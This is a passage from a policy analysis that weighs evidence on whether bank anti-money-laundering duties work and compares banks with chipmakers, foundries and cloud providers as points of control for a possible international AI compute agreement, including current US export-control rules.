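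Florida regulates banks directly, requiring them to judge customers by objective standards, not politics. The Treasury warned in 2024 that such state laws could hamper banks' efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. A newspaper report that a customer bribes officials is bad publicity but also a legitimate warning sign. Banks can get around such bans by relabeling their reasons, and according to Brown, the OCC has warned that they may use compliance as a pretext.

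Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms at no charge to the customer. It can accept a bank's evidence in confidence, so it can examine a suspicion that the bank cannot explain to the customer. The other remedies stop applying once a bank mentions crime, but an ombudsman can ask whether the bank had any basis for doing so. The drawbacks for enforcement are a slightly greater risk of leaks and some time that investigators must spend explaining cases to another official.

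An ombudsman could also change the bank's financial incentive to close accounts. After fees, keeping an account like Harrow Plant's costs the bank an expected $500 a year. If 5 percent of the customers it dropped won a complaint, an average award of $10,000 would make closing the account cost as much as keeping it for a year (0.05 × $10,000 = $500). For an account that would have lasted five years, the average award would have to be $50,000. Awards for distress in Britain are usually a few hundred pounds, which can console a customer but is too little to change the bank's decision. Higher awards would make banks keep some criminals along with the honest customers. That drawback would be easier to accept for refused compute customers, because there are few enough of them for an official to examine each case.

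## Whether bank enforcement against money laundering works for its cost

The harm to honest customers would be easier to accept if the system prevented a lot of crime. For that to happen, states have to pass the laws, firms have to follow them, the authorities have to catch criminal money, and criminals have to commit fewer crimes as a result. Any of these steps can succeed while the next one fails, so defenders who praise the spread of the laws and critics who point to the small sums recovered may both be right.

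### Do states pass the laws?

In 2022, FATF reviewed its previous round of evaluations and reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012. That is an impressive result for standards that are not legally binding. FATF's lists probably contributed, since listed states changed their laws more often than others, though some governments passed laws mainly to avoid being listed.

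The same review gave countries much lower ratings for results. Only a few of the roughly 120 countries received a good rating for how well banks and other private firms prevented laundering, the part of the system that depends on deputization.

Some researchers doubt the good ratings too. Ronald Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, argued that FATF applies the label "outcome" to outputs and activities. For example, a state does well on one outcome by investigating and prosecuting launderers, whether or not laundering becomes rarer. The same year, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday wrote that FATF's evaluations bear little resemblance to what social scientists mean by evaluation, which is assessing "how well an intervention does in achieving its goals". Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, concluded from a long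 review of the evidence that the countries that pushed for the system have been unwilling to carry out critical parts of it.

The system has been good at spreading laws and worse at getting governments to use them. Many governments that passed the travel rule for crypto-assets, for example, have yet to take any action under it. FATF could show how common this is by publishing yearly counts of inspections, penalties and prosecutions for every country. If most of the new laws went unused, the rise from 36 to 76 percent would mean much less.

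### Do firms comply, and what does it cost them?

By 2013 JPMorgan had added 4,000 compliance staff and HSBC 3,000, according to *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026). But a review by Nazzari and Reuter found that major banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations because they lack either the commitment or the skills and systems. Nazzari and Reuter also blame inadequate supervision. The review found that some banks are too aggressive with customers while others ignore dubious transactions, according to the University of Maryland, where Reuter teaches.

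Cases like TD Bank's can't show how common failure is, since regulators investigate banks they already suspect. The Italian inspections described earlier are more encouraging, because banks reported more after supervisors disciplined them. Firms seem to do the work that examiners can see and do the rest unevenly. Regulators could learn more by testing a random sample of banks every year with invented customers, as researchers did with shell-company providers. Several years of improving results would be a good reason to think better of the system.

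The cost is also uncertain, partly because the most widely quoted figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells software for checking customers and benefits when banks think their present methods cost too much. Its 2018 survey, which Ağca and colleagues cite, put the cost to American financial institutions at $25.3 billion a year. A worldwide survey for the same company in 2023 put it at about $206 billion. For Britain, *Debanked* (2024), from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, gives £34 billion a year, which it says is twice what the country spends on policing all other crimes. The £34 billion matches a figure LexisNexis published in 2023, so it is probably not an independent estimate.

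Surveys of this kind rely on managers' estimates. Managers have to decide which costs to count, and a bank would do some of the checking anyway to protect itself from fraud. The 2018 survey put the cost at 0.08 percent of assets for large banks and 0.83 percent for small ones. American banks typically earn a profit of about 1 percent of assets, so small banks either spend nearly as much on compliance as they earn or overstate the cost. The finding that small banks bear a heavier burden is more reliable than the exact figures. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also found that the burden relative to size was about eight times heavier for small banks, since a bank needs much of the software and staff however few customers it has.

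The surveys leave out what customers lose through delayed payments and closed accounts. A better estimate would need audited figures that separate the cost of anti-money-laundering duties from the cost of banks' other compliance work, and no regulator requires banks to produce them.

### How much criminal money do the authorities catch?

The best-known estimate of criminal money comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *Estimating illicit financial flows* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) combined earlier estimates by academics, companies and international bodies. It put criminals' earnings in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, or 3.6 percent of world output, and the amount available to launder at about $1.6 trillion.

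The second figure is smaller because criminals spend some of their income on ordinary living. For cocaine, the researchers estimated that traffickers made $84 billion in gross profit, and that 92 percent of wholesale profits but only 46 percent of retail profits were available for laundering, because street dealers live on much of what they earn. That left about $53 billion to launder.

The US State Department collected the seizure figures. Authorities in 38 of 62 countries had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, more than 80 percent of it in North America. That is about 0.2 percent of $1.6 trillion. By comparison, authorities seize more than 20 percent of illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of cocaine.

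*Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), by the police agency Europol, gives a higher rate, based on a survey of national asset recovery offices. Europol estimated that EU states froze about €2.4 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, or 2.2 percent of the estimated €110 billion that illicit markets in the EU earned each year. It estimated that they finally confiscated about €1.2 billion a year, or 1.1 percent.

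Europol's figures may be too low. Only 15 offices supplied data on confiscation. Europol excluded the highest and lowest amounts reported, calculated the average share of national output that the rest represented, and applied that share to the whole EU. In every year of the survey, the highest amount was between €1.5 billion and €4.0 billion, more than Europol's estimate for all the member states together. Some offices reported the total they held rather than what they had taken that year, so the highest amounts may count the same assets repeatedly. If they don't, they alone averaged about 2 percent of estimated criminal proceeds, nearly double Europol's figure for the whole EU.

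The harshest assessment is *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), which found that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the figures behind this finding.

| Source | Criminal money in a year | Caught in a year | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker | $1.6 trillion available to launder | $3.1 billion seized | 0.2% |
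| Europol | €110 billion earned in EU illicit markets | €2.4 billion frozen, €1.2 billion confiscated | 2.2% and 1.1% |
| Pol | $3 trillion earned | $3 billion recovered | 0.1% |

Of the three, only Pol compares the cost of enforcement with the amount recovered. He estimates that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. With $3 billion recovered, compliance costs $100 for every dollar recovered, or about $103 with the penalties. For every $1,000 that criminals earn, businesses spend about $100 on compliance and the authorities recover one dollar. If the true cost were only a third of Pol's figure, businesses would still spend $33 for each dollar recovered. He admits that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive.

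### How solid is the total?

The share of criminal income confiscated depends heavily on an estimate of that income, which nobody can check. Europol's estimate of €110 billion is 0.9 percent of EU output, while UNODC's estimate for the world is 3.6 percent of output. If criminals in the EU also earned 3.6 percent of output, the share confiscated would be about 0.3 percent instead of 1.1 percent. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from which crimes they include.

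Newer estimates may not independently confirm UNODC's. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates from the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime of $3.6 trillion in criminal proceeds and $2.7 trillion in laundering, or 3.6 and 2.7 percent of world output. Those are exactly UNODC's percentages for 2009, so somebody probably applied them to a larger world economy. Pol's $3 trillion is also close to 3.6 percent of world output in the late 2010s. Europol warned that many figures in this field are "mythical numbers", a phrase it took from a 1984 article by Reuter.

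Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that authorities catch very little. For the $3.1 billion in UNODC's data to be even 5 percent of the money laundered, the world total would have to be only $62 billion, barely more than the $53 billion the same researchers estimated for cocaine alone. Adding the missing countries could raise the amount seized, but the data already included most of the large seizures.

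There is more disagreement about why the share is so low. Pietschmann and Walker thought the international rules were adequate and blamed governments for carrying them out badly. Pol calls it a "convenient fiction" to blame banks for poor implementation, and suspects that the rules are badly designed. The North American figures lend him some support. Authorities there seized more than those in any other region, but if the total was about $2.5 billion, it was only 7 percent of the $35 billion in profits that cocaine alone generated in the region. The seizures covered other crimes as well, so the true rate was lower.

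Complete national records of the assets that authorities froze, confiscated and actually collected would improve these estimates. Europol recommended a central register of such assets. The register would be more useful if it also recorded whether a bank's report had led investigators to the money, because police would have found some of it anyway. Results would be easier to measure under an AI agreement, because inspectors could use chipmakers' sales records to calculate what share of the chips they had traced.

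### What the recovery rate leaves out

Defenders of the system argue that recovered money is the wrong measure of success, just as the value of returned stolen cars would be for a police force. Pietschmann and Walker, despite their low estimate, wrote that the main reason for these laws is to let investigators follow money to the underlying crimes and break up the groups behind them. Pol's ratio also compares two different kinds of thing, because confiscation only moves money from one owner to another, whereas compliance uses up people's working time.

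The evidence supports part of this reply. Even Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. An earlier review, Levi and Reuter's *Money Laundering* (2006), found that it helped convict some criminals who would otherwise have escaped, though fewer than its advocates had expected. American tax investigators search banks' filings in nearly all their criminal cases, but this doesn't prove that the cases depended on what they found. To know that, agencies would have to record which cases would have failed without a bank's report.

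The system might still deter enough crime to justify its cost. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm to others, then on Pol's figures the system would justify its $300 billion annual cost by keeping crime 10 percent lower than it would otherwise be. Some crimes do more harm than that. UNODC put the social cost of drug use at about twice the traffickers' income, and at that rate a 5 percent reduction would be enough. But its estimates of criminal proceeds range from 2.3 to 5.5 percent of world output. That range is too wide to detect a change of 5 or 10 percent, so such estimates can't show whether the system is worth its cost.

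Laundering controls can deter crime only up to a point. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak 2025) models a criminal who can also spend dirty money directly. Suppose a trafficker has $1 million in cash and a launderer charges 10 percent, leaving him $900,000 in clean money. If the dirty cash is worth $800,000 to him because he can use it to buy cars and more drugs, he will stop laundering once the fee passes 20 percent. Even perfect controls would therefore leave him only $100,000 worse off than he is now. A street dealer who spends all his earnings on rent and food would lose nothing. A corrupt minister who wants to buy a house in London has much more to lose, so the controls may deter him better.

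The IEA would cut the rules back to where they stood before 2017, or further, arguing that governments have no evidence of benefits and have not tried to find any. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that there are no benefits. But governments have imposed these costs for more than three decades, and they should have to show what the public has gained.

### Does crime fall?

Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the controls are supposed to reduce laundering as an evil in itself or the crimes that produce the money. One can fall without the other, since a trafficker who stops using banks may sell as many drugs as before.

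Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. The price is a useful clue because launderers' commissions should rise if banks make their work harder and riskier. Reuter calls the results of the worldwide effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes the American system as complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective, although it also stresses that effectiveness is hard to measure. It proposes eight principles for improving the system rather than scaling it back.

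Two studies come closer to separating cause from coincidence. The first, *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026), examines Colombia, the world's largest cocaine producer. In 2008 the Colombian government required financial institutions to adopt a system for managing laundering risk, known by its Spanish acronym, SARLAFT. The paper compares how bank deposits changed after the rule in municipalities where police had previously confiscated a lot of cocaine and in other municipalities. In the working-paper version, deposits grew more slowly in the drug-trafficking municipalities after the rule. Growth was 1.2 percentage points lower, about an eighth below its earlier average, for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the drug trade, a fairly typical gap between municipalities.

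The drop appeared only about 18 months after the rule, when prosecutors began to receive far more laundering cases. Colombia had asked its banks to know their customers since 1996, with little effect. In 2005 its financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation. This suggests banks responded more to enforcement than to the text of the rule.

The policy also hurt people with no connection to drugs. Banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending in other parts of the country. The researchers matched more than 20,000 mostly private firms with their lenders and found that small firms suffered. Sales fell 9.3 percent more and financial debt 24.3 percent more when a firm's exposure through its banks was one standard deviation higher. The compliance surveys do not include this kind of cost.

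The Colombian study is the best evidence that the rules can keep dirty money out of banks, but it doesn't show where the money went. Traffickers may have kept it in cash, put it into property or taken it abroad, and some of the lost deposits may have belonged to honest people whom banks had become reluctant to serve. The drug trade also didn't shrink in the long run. By 2017 Colombia could produce an estimated 1,379 tonnes of cocaine a year, 31 percent more than the year before.

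Ağca and colleagues studied the tightening of U.S. enforcement in 2012, the year of the HSBC settlement, by comparing counties that the White House had designated as major drug-trafficking areas with other counties from 2010 to 2016. In the drug-trafficking counties, small banks closed branches and lost deposits while large banks expanded, so the total number of branches hardly changed. Total lending to small businesses did not change noticeably either. The number of business establishments rose by about 1 percent relative to other counties, and house prices also rose. The researchers' explanation is that large banks lent through standardized and government-backed programs, and that some of the small banks they displaced had been less efficient.

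The American economy did better after the change than the Colombian one because large banks replaced the lending that small ones withdrew, whereas Colombian banks lost money they had been lending elsewhere. A rule's side effects seem to depend on whether other firms can take over the business that some firms give up. Cloud computing is already concentrated in a few large providers, and a high fixed cost of checking customers would probably concentrate it further.

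The study also used FBI data on offences such as murder, robbery and theft, and found no noticeable difference between the drug-trafficking counties and the rest after 2012. This is only weak evidence that enforcement fails to reduce crime. The data do not cover drug sales, fraud or corruption, which produce much of the money that criminals launder, and a comparison between counties would miss any reduction that was equal everywhere. Still, if the drug trade depended heavily on banks, one would expect stricter enforcement to have some visible effect on crime in the counties where the trade was concentrated.

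There is no good evidence that bank enforcement reduces crime, and only thin evidence that it doesn't. A long record of what launderers charge, taken from seized ledgers and undercover operations, could change that. If commissions had doubled since a country began serious enforcement, that would be strong evidence that the controls make laundering harder. Supervisors could also choose at random which banks to inspect closely. Researchers could then compare the crimes and convictions linked to those banks with those linked to other banks, without worrying that supervisors had picked the worst ones. Random inspection would be easier to build into a new system than to add to an old one, so governments that deputized chip sellers or cloud companies could start it in the first year.

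## Compute supply chains and banking compared as points of control

Governments that deputized the compute industry would have far fewer firms to supervise than bank regulators do. The United States alone has more than 4,000 insured banks and about as many credit unions, and close to 300,000 financial institutions and other filers have registered to send reports to FinCEN. In the compute industry, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three make the memory those chips need, and five own most of the world's AI compute.

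### From lithography machine to cloud

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the Dutch company ASML's share of EUV machines at 100 percent. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all kinds in 2025 (ASML, 2026), few enough for an inspector to follow each one to its factory.

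Foundries use these machines to make processors. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) ranks foundries by revenue from all chips, including those in phones and cars. TSMC's share of advanced chips is higher than its share of this total, at about 90 percent according to Curl and Rozenshtein. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three HBM makers. According to the research organization Epoch AI, TSMC also controls nearly all the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processor and memory.

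Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the output of five chip designers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, and puts Nvidia's share at about two-thirds. Curl and Rozenshtein cite 80 to 95 percent, which probably leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centers. The companies that own the chips are at the end of the chain, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

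| Stage | Main firms and shares | Home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Foundries (all chips, second quarter of 2026) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory (second quarter of 2026) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, South Korea, United States | Counterpoint Research |
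| Chip designers (compute shipped, last quarter of 2025) | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | United States, except Huawei (China) | Voronoi |
| Server makers | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and others; no comparable shares | United States, Taiwan, China | |
| Owners of data-center chips (end of 2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% together; Chinese companies just over 5% | United States, China | Epoch AI |

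Server makers are the hardest to count because resellers in many countries buy and resell their machines. The table omits colocation providers, which house other companies' machines, because they own no chips.

The five American owners in the last row, often called hyperscalers, raised their combined share from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers depend on them. OpenAI rents computing power mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents it mostly from Amazon and Google.

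FATF had to bring some 200 jurisdictions into its network because money can move through banks in any country. An agreement on chip supply could begin with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China, plus Japan and Germany, which make important parts and equipment. More countries would have to join as companies built data centers elsewhere, but those data centers would still need chips from the first group.

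### How compute differs from money

| | Money in a bank | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm sees | The parties and the amount, seldom the crime | A seller sees the buyer and the number of chips; a cloud company also sees how long they run and probably what kind of job it is |
| Is it physical? | Hardly; a deposit is an entry in a ledger | Yes, though customers can rent it from abroad |
| How long does it last? | Indefinitely | Several years |
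| Can a violator split it up? | Yes, to the cent | Yes, but training becomes slower or harder |
| What can replace it? | Cash, crypto-assets, gold, false invoices | Older or Chinese chips in larger numbers, better algorithms |

A forbidden training run on 60,000 H100 chips would draw 42 megawatts for the chips alone, at 700 watts each. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the rest of the data center roughly doubles that, bringing the total to about as much electricity as 70,000 American homes use. The local power company would notice the demand and a satellite could photograph the building, whereas a laundered deposit leaves hardly any trace outside the banks' own records.

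Renting chips removes much of this advantage. A customer in one country can use chips in another almost as easily as sending a wire transfer, without moving any hardware. The data center is still visible, but nobody outside can see whose job is running in it, so investigators would depend on the cloud company's identity checks much as they depend on a bank's.

Compute is also scarcer than banking services. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a chip can perform only a finite number of operations, so nobody else can use it while one user takes up all of them. A developer turned away by a large cloud company may therefore struggle to find 60,000 free chips elsewhere, while a money launderer can try another bank. Stored chips also fall further behind with each new generation, whereas money hidden in a warehouse loses value only to inflation.

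### Two dozen alerts

Suppose five of 1,000 large compute customers are breaking the rules. Software with the same error rates as the bank's would raise about 24 alerts, four on violators and 20 on honest customers (0.02 × 995). Only one alert in six would be correct, compared with one in 26 at the bank, but one analyst could review all 24 in less than six months, spending a week on each.

A missed violator is a bigger worry than the 20 false alarms. A bank that misses 200 launderers in 1,000 may still make laundering harder, but a single missed training run could be the one the agreement was meant to prevent. If the software has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each violator, it has only a 33 percent chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). Cloud companies could handle the alerts from a much more sensitive setting. If the software flagged 98 percent of violators and 10 percent of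 honest customers, it would raise about 104 alerts and have a 90 percent chance of catching all five violators. At the bank with a million customers, the same setting would raise about 100,000 alerts.

A smaller share of alerts would be correct if violators could manage with less compute. Suppose the authorities had to lower the threshold until it covered 50,000 customers. With the original error rates, the software would raise about 1,000 alerts, of which still only four would be correct.

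### Ways around the chokepoints

About a quarter of the world's AI compute belongs neither to the five hyperscalers nor to Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so this share is nearly five million. Large companies such as CoreWeave and xAI own some of it, but smaller cloud providers and other buyers own much of it. A training run on 60,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than 1 percent of it.

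Nvidia could not easily trace all the chips it sells. Four or five customers supplied about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and all its other customers supplied the rest. The company that takes delivery may be a server assembler rather than the eventual user, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. In such a sale, Nvidia is like a correspondent bank, which knows the bank it deals with but not that bank's customers, and smugglers exploit this lack of knowledge.

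Chinese-made chips are even harder for foreign companies to track. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after tighter controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports to China. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was only 3 percent of what the five designers shipped but more than twice what the forbidden run would need. No American chip seller or cloud company would see those sales. An agreement would need Beijing to deputize Huawei and its suppliers, and other governments would have to trust the information Beijing passed on.

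Other parts of a Chinese supply chain are growing too. The memory maker CXMT raised its share of the general memory market from 4 to 10 percent in a year, although Counterpoint lists no Chinese company among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. A third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went to China, mostly for plants that make older generations of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

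Curl and Rozenshtein report a dispute over whether American export controls have sped this up by pushing China to invest in its own industry. Foundry revenue shows little sign of a surge. China's three largest foundries held 8.5 percent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. But the AI boom has increased TSMC's sales and so reduced everyone else's share, and market share is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make for itself.

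Better algorithms could weaken the scheme more than Chinese chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need 7,500 in two years and fewer than 1,000 in four. A fixed compute threshold would therefore come to catch too little, whereas inflation has made the $10,000 cash threshold catch too much. Developers with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, so the most capable models would probably still come from large clusters. Deputized suppliers could therefore monitor frontier development for a long time, but they could keep a particular capability out of reach for only a few years.

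A developer could also spread one run over several sites. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across more than one data center, using its own fast connections. Ordinary internet links are much slower, but training methods that exchange data less often can work over them. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on machines across three continents, though it used only about a hundred H100s at a time, far fewer than the largest runs. A developer could use this approach to avoid reporting, much as a launderer splits deposits. If it rented 1,000 chips from each of 60 clouds, each provider might see an order too small to report, and someone would have to add up the orders by beneficial owner to detect the run.

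A duty on sellers would also miss the chips they had already sold. Those chips would quickly become a smaller share of the total while sales kept growing. The five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of everything sold by then. But if an agreement cut chip sales, old chips would make up a large part of the stock for longer, since they generally work for several years. A duty on cloud companies could cover many of these chips, because the companies still have them in their data centers.

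### Which firms should carry the duty

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that controls become less precise the further up the supply chain they are applied. A chipmaker that must refuse a sale can't separate climate modeling from weapons research, whereas a company closer to the user may know what the chips are for. Much of the world's AI compute does work that no agreement is likely to forbid. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

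The objection that compute controls are too blunt is strong against a duty to refuse sales but weak against a duty to record them, since recording a sale doesn't stop anyone's research. How blunt a control is also depends on which upstream firms it covers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. A duty to report every advanced die would therefore burden phone makers, while a reporting duty on packaging firms would fall almost entirely on AI chips.

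What states agree to limit also matters. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that upstream controls suit harms a regulator can identify without knowing the context, which again favors limiting quantities over banning some dangerous kind of model.

Curl and Rozenshtein also apply the accident-law principle that responsibility should rest with the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They admit that people will often disagree about who that is. The developer can avoid a forbidden run most cheaply, by not starting it. But a duty on the developer works only if some government can and will punish violations. Where offenders are abroad or anonymous, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend controls on chips and cloud services.

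Which supplier is easiest to deputize depends on how the developer gets its compute. If it rents, the cloud company already measures its use for billing and can cut it off at once, as a bank can freeze an account. If it buys chips, the seller is the last outside company to handle them. Google designs its own chips, which provide nearly 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents of compute. The only outside companies that could report on those chips are its manufacturing partners and memory suppliers.

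Checking has drawbacks besides its cost. Apart from the risk to trade secrets, Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials could use a power to cut off compute against companies they dislike, as critics said officials had done with banks. A mistaken cut-off could stop an honest company's work overnight. A chipmaker or packager that only reports large orders cannot interrupt anyone's work, and it learns little about what customers do with the chips. That is a good reason to have these firms count chips even where a cloud company could do it more cheaply.

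## What export controls already require of chip sellers and foundries

The United States already makes chip sellers, foundries and packaging companies do some of what an AI agreement would require of them. Its export controls are meant mainly to keep advanced chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The controls reach far beyond American companies, because BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools, and it is extremely hard to make such chips without them. TSMC in Taiwan therefore has to follow BIS's rules, much as a foreign bank that handles dollars has to satisfy the US Treasury.

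BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, and shipping one to China requires a licence.

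### When a seller counts as knowing

BIS can fine a company for shipping a controlled chip directly to China without a licence, even if the company made an honest mistake. If a reseller instead ships chips to a country where no licence is required and the buyer sends them on to China, the reseller has usually broken the law only if it knew the buyer would do so.

The rules define knowledge of a violation broadly. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" of one, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller ignores facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The standard is still less strict than the one for American banks, which must report when they have "reason to suspect" a customer.

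Sellers apply this standard by checking orders for red flags, which are signs of a possible violation. BIS publishes a list of them, and the rules of December 2024 added eight, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Suppose a newly founded trading company orders 512 H100s from a server reseller, offers more than the usual price and gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. The price and the address are red flags, so the reseller must find out who will use the chips and where. If the buyer names a data center and the data center confirms the order, the reseller can ship the chips and keep the record. If doubts remain, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

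The reseller doesn't have to tell BIS about a buyer it turns away, and the trading company can go to another reseller, who won't know about the first refusal. In Kraakman's terms, export controls make chip sellers gatekeepers but, for most sales, not whistleblowers.

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on diversion, meaning the rerouting of chips to forbidden users, with warning signs specific to AI chips. One is a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data center whose operator cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. BIS advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who ultimately owns it, and to get a written statement of how it will use the chips. Banks have no equivalent of the power check. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 512 H100s need about 700 kilowatts, which a company renting a small office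 can't supply.

Sellers also have to trace ownership. Since November 2023, they have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This resembles a bank's search for a beneficial owner, except that it ends at a parent company's headquarters instead of a person. Some exporters thought the duty had lapsed in 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a wider set of chip rules. In May, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the duty still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy advanced chips.

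In November BIS stated that sellers had always needed a licence if a Chinese company was the real purchaser, even when somebody else took delivery. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves, including those that had read it more narrowly, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about earlier data-center deals "contestable". Chip sellers, like banks, thus risk having past deals judged in hindsight.

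### The foundry rule

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies.

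A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, so it may not know what it is making. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to help by creating a red flag for any product that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. The preamble to its January 2025 rule explained why the red flag had failed, though it did not mention the Huawei processor (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence, and contracts could forbid a foundry from examining a customer's design. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

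The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a processor made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced technology, BIS presumes the processor is a 3A090.a data-center chip. Many ordinary chips, including those in phones, fall under this presumption, so BIS provided three ways to overcome it.

| Who vouches for the chip | What BIS requires |
|---|---|
| Its designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for "authorized" status |
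| A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | The foundry attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved | The company attests to the same limit |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count covers the whole package. If a foundry's process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, a 300-square-millimeter die has 27 billion transistors and is under the limit, but a package with two such dies has 54 billion and exceeds it. A foundry can calculate the figure without seeing the design, because it knows its own process and the die's size.

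BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and 24 packaging companies. Other designers could qualify as authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or a country on BIS's list of friendly countries, and had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also had to agree to give their foundry information, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.

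The quarterly report lists each authorized designer and the type and quantity of controlled chips sold to it. It includes a vetting form with questions about whether there is reason to doubt that the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on a US government list of restricted parties, and whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because a few foundries can check a much larger number of designers.

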